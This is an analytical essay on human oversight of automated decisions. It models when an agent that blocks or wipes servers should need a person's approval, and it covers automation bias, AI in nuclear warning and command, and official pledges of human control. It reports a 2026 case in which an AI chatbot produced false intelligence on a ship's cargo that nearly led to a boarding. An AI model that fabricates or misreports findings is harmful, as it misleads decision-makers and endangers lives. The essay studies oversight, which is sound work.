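Suppose the agent has already watched the server for one period at a hazard of 0.1, and acts or asks a person for a decision only after a positive signal. The person takes another period to answer, approves every correct wipe and rejects 80% of mistaken ones. A block causes a loss of 3 per period and cuts the hazard by four-fifths, to 0.02.

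| Arrangement | Delay after a positive signal | Harmless parties' servers wiped | Hostile parties' attacks that succeed | Average loss | Average loss if the person approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | None | 10% | 19% | 10 | 10 |
| Agent recommends, person approves | One period | 2% | 27% | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Agent blocks, person decides on the wipe | One period, with the server blocked | 2% | 21% | 9.9 | 11.8 |

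Requiring approval prevents most wrongful wipes, but more attacks land while the agent waits for an answer. Even a perfect reviewer answering at this speed would leave the average loss at 10.8, which is worse than letting the agent act alone. If the reviewer answered in a tenth of a period, the loss would fall to about 8.4. The agent should therefore call the reviewer while still watching the adversary, as with other preparations.

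The block makes it practical to use a slow reviewer, but if the reviewer catches fewer than 75% of mistakes, the company would do better to let the agent act alone.

Requiring approval helps much more when a wrongful action does more harm. If wiping a healthy server caused a loss of 400, perhaps because a hospital depended on it, the average loss would be 31.6 if the agent acted alone, 15.6 if it needed approval, and 14.2 if it applied a block and left the decision to a person. An approval rule that makes sense for a hospital's records could waste time if applied to a test server.

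Against a fast intruder, a containment-only agent can block first and gather evidence afterwards. At a hazard of 0.5, an agent that blocks at once, watches for a period and then leaves the wipe to a person would lose about 15.5 on average, compared with 24 for wiping immediately. An agent with permission to both block and wipe would lose 13, because it could wipe the server without waiting for the person. The company may still think that keeping a person responsible for the wipe justifies the extra loss of 2.5.

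The person responsible for authorising the action must have real control over the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. An employee who has ten seconds to press an "approve" button is in roughly that position.

### Why a person's approval may not be enough

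Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

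A more recent case comes from the war with Iran. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to prepare it.

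*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

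CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source's remark that the episode "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Either way, the analyst did not catch the error before it affected a military operation.

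People had several chances to stop this operation, and they eventually did so by re-examining the original evidence, which someone could have done before the aircraft left. A cargo ship is slow, so waiting probably carried little risk and had high value. The familiar format probably made things worse, since officers had less reason to wonder where the claim came from.

A person with the authority to refuse a strike also needs accurate information, because people approve bad strikes even without AI. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched two missiles at two US jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted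 in The Washington Times, 2025).

Extra time isn't always enough either. A US missile hit an Iranian school in late February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a finding that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not share data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard complex as the kind of target planners select in advance, so they probably had more than a minute to check it. If Semafor's sources are right to blame people instead of AI, the case is good evidence that people can still miss a crucial fact even when the process is slow and requires human approval, but it is not evidence of automation bias.

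A company can measure how good its reviewers are by occasionally sending them a recommendation it knows to be wrong. These tests matter most when the agent is usually right, because a reviewer who approved everything would then have an excellent record. A reviewer who catches 75% of mistakes, the break-even rate above, would catch 11 planted mistakes in a row only about 4% of the time, so 11 tests without a miss are fairly strong evidence that a reviewer does better than that. The tests should be hard to distinguish from real cases, and the company must make sure that approving one doesn't wipe anything.

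### AI in nuclear warning and command

The same disagreement about people and machines appears in the debate on nuclear weapons, where far more is at stake and there may be only minutes to decide. Most of this debate concerns AI that helps people interpret warnings or choose a response, and hardly anyone in it wants AI to decide whether to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) review the arguments on both sides in *Out of the Loop*. Optimists expect AI to process far more sensor data than people can, which could reduce false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders more time to think. AI could also look for weaknesses in a country's own command systems and help verify arms control agreements from satellite images.

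In the model by Barrett and colleagues, staff run out of time to resolve about 40% of false alarms about a submarine attack on the United States. If AI halved the average time it takes to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to 16%. But this benefit would be lost if leaders responded to the faster analysis by halving the time they allowed for the decision, because the share would return to 40%.

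In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. AI could have these effects without access to the weapons. For example, a president who must read twice as many analyses in the same ten minutes can give each only half as much attention.

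Overconfidence could also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. In the earlier example of a rare attack, about 1% of the sensor's alarms were real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about 9% of alarms would be real. Officers who had watched the system perform almost perfectly for years might think an alarm was far more likely to be real than that.

There is also little data to train such a system on, since nobody has fought a nuclear war with large numbers of missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their fears, and its estimates reflected that selection. They also cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21%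 of those teams launched a nuclear attack. Both sides have a reason to move first when one might be able to disable the other's command system.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that such arguments generally make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will affect behaviour. This is a fair criticism, because an attacker who is unsure whether an AI-assisted attack would work could also hesitate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted from more realistic threats. Slovic and Lin would probably agree at least in part, since their concern is how AI affects the people in charge.

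Supporters of military AI often share its critics' opposition to reducing human involvement in nuclear launch decisions. Peters (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The dispute is therefore over advice, because a model that advises on escalation could still mislead a president who makes the final decision alone. In the simulated crises described earlier, small changes in the wording of a prompt changed the models' choices a great deal, which is a reason for caution about relying on their advice.

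Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 analysis and judge that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work continues in some nuclear areas, such as the cybersecurity of command systems. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary intelligence also informs nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes many conventional networks and sensors that connect to the nuclear system or could do so. A false report like the one about the Chinese ship could therefore reach a president even if the nuclear system itself used no AI.

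#### Automated launch as a threat

One argument for removing people from the decision is about credibility rather than accuracy. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader could back down. Setting a machine to launch automatically removes that option. The Soviet system often called Dead Hand or Perimeter was only partly automated, since people at its reserve command post still had to order the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe that system as defensive and warn that a state could use full automation to support aggression.

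Three survey experiments described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat Putin controlled. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% when Putin kept control to 20% when the launch was automated.

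In a second survey of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. The 117 members of Parliament who took part were more inclined to give in to the automated threat but, unlike the public, did not think it significantly more likely to cause an accidental launch.

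These results show that automation can make a threat more frightening in a written scenario. They are weaker evidence about a real crisis, because the participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real adversary would find that hard to verify and might suspect a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. A state that built one would give up all the benefits of waiting in order to look more determined, and a false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

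### Official commitments on human control

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a "human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. Russia has made no equivalent public commitment.

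The American promise covers actions that inform the president's decision, which should include judging whether a warning is real. The statement with China covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow an automated system to produce the warning and recommend the response.

For other weapons, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI. But its organisations use different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, according to CNN's reporting on the Chinese ship.

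Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A president who had three minutes to approve a machine's summary would arguably satisfy the statement with China on human control. A stricter agreement could require officers to check the original sensor data before a warning reaches the president, as they did by calling the radar and satellite sites during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.
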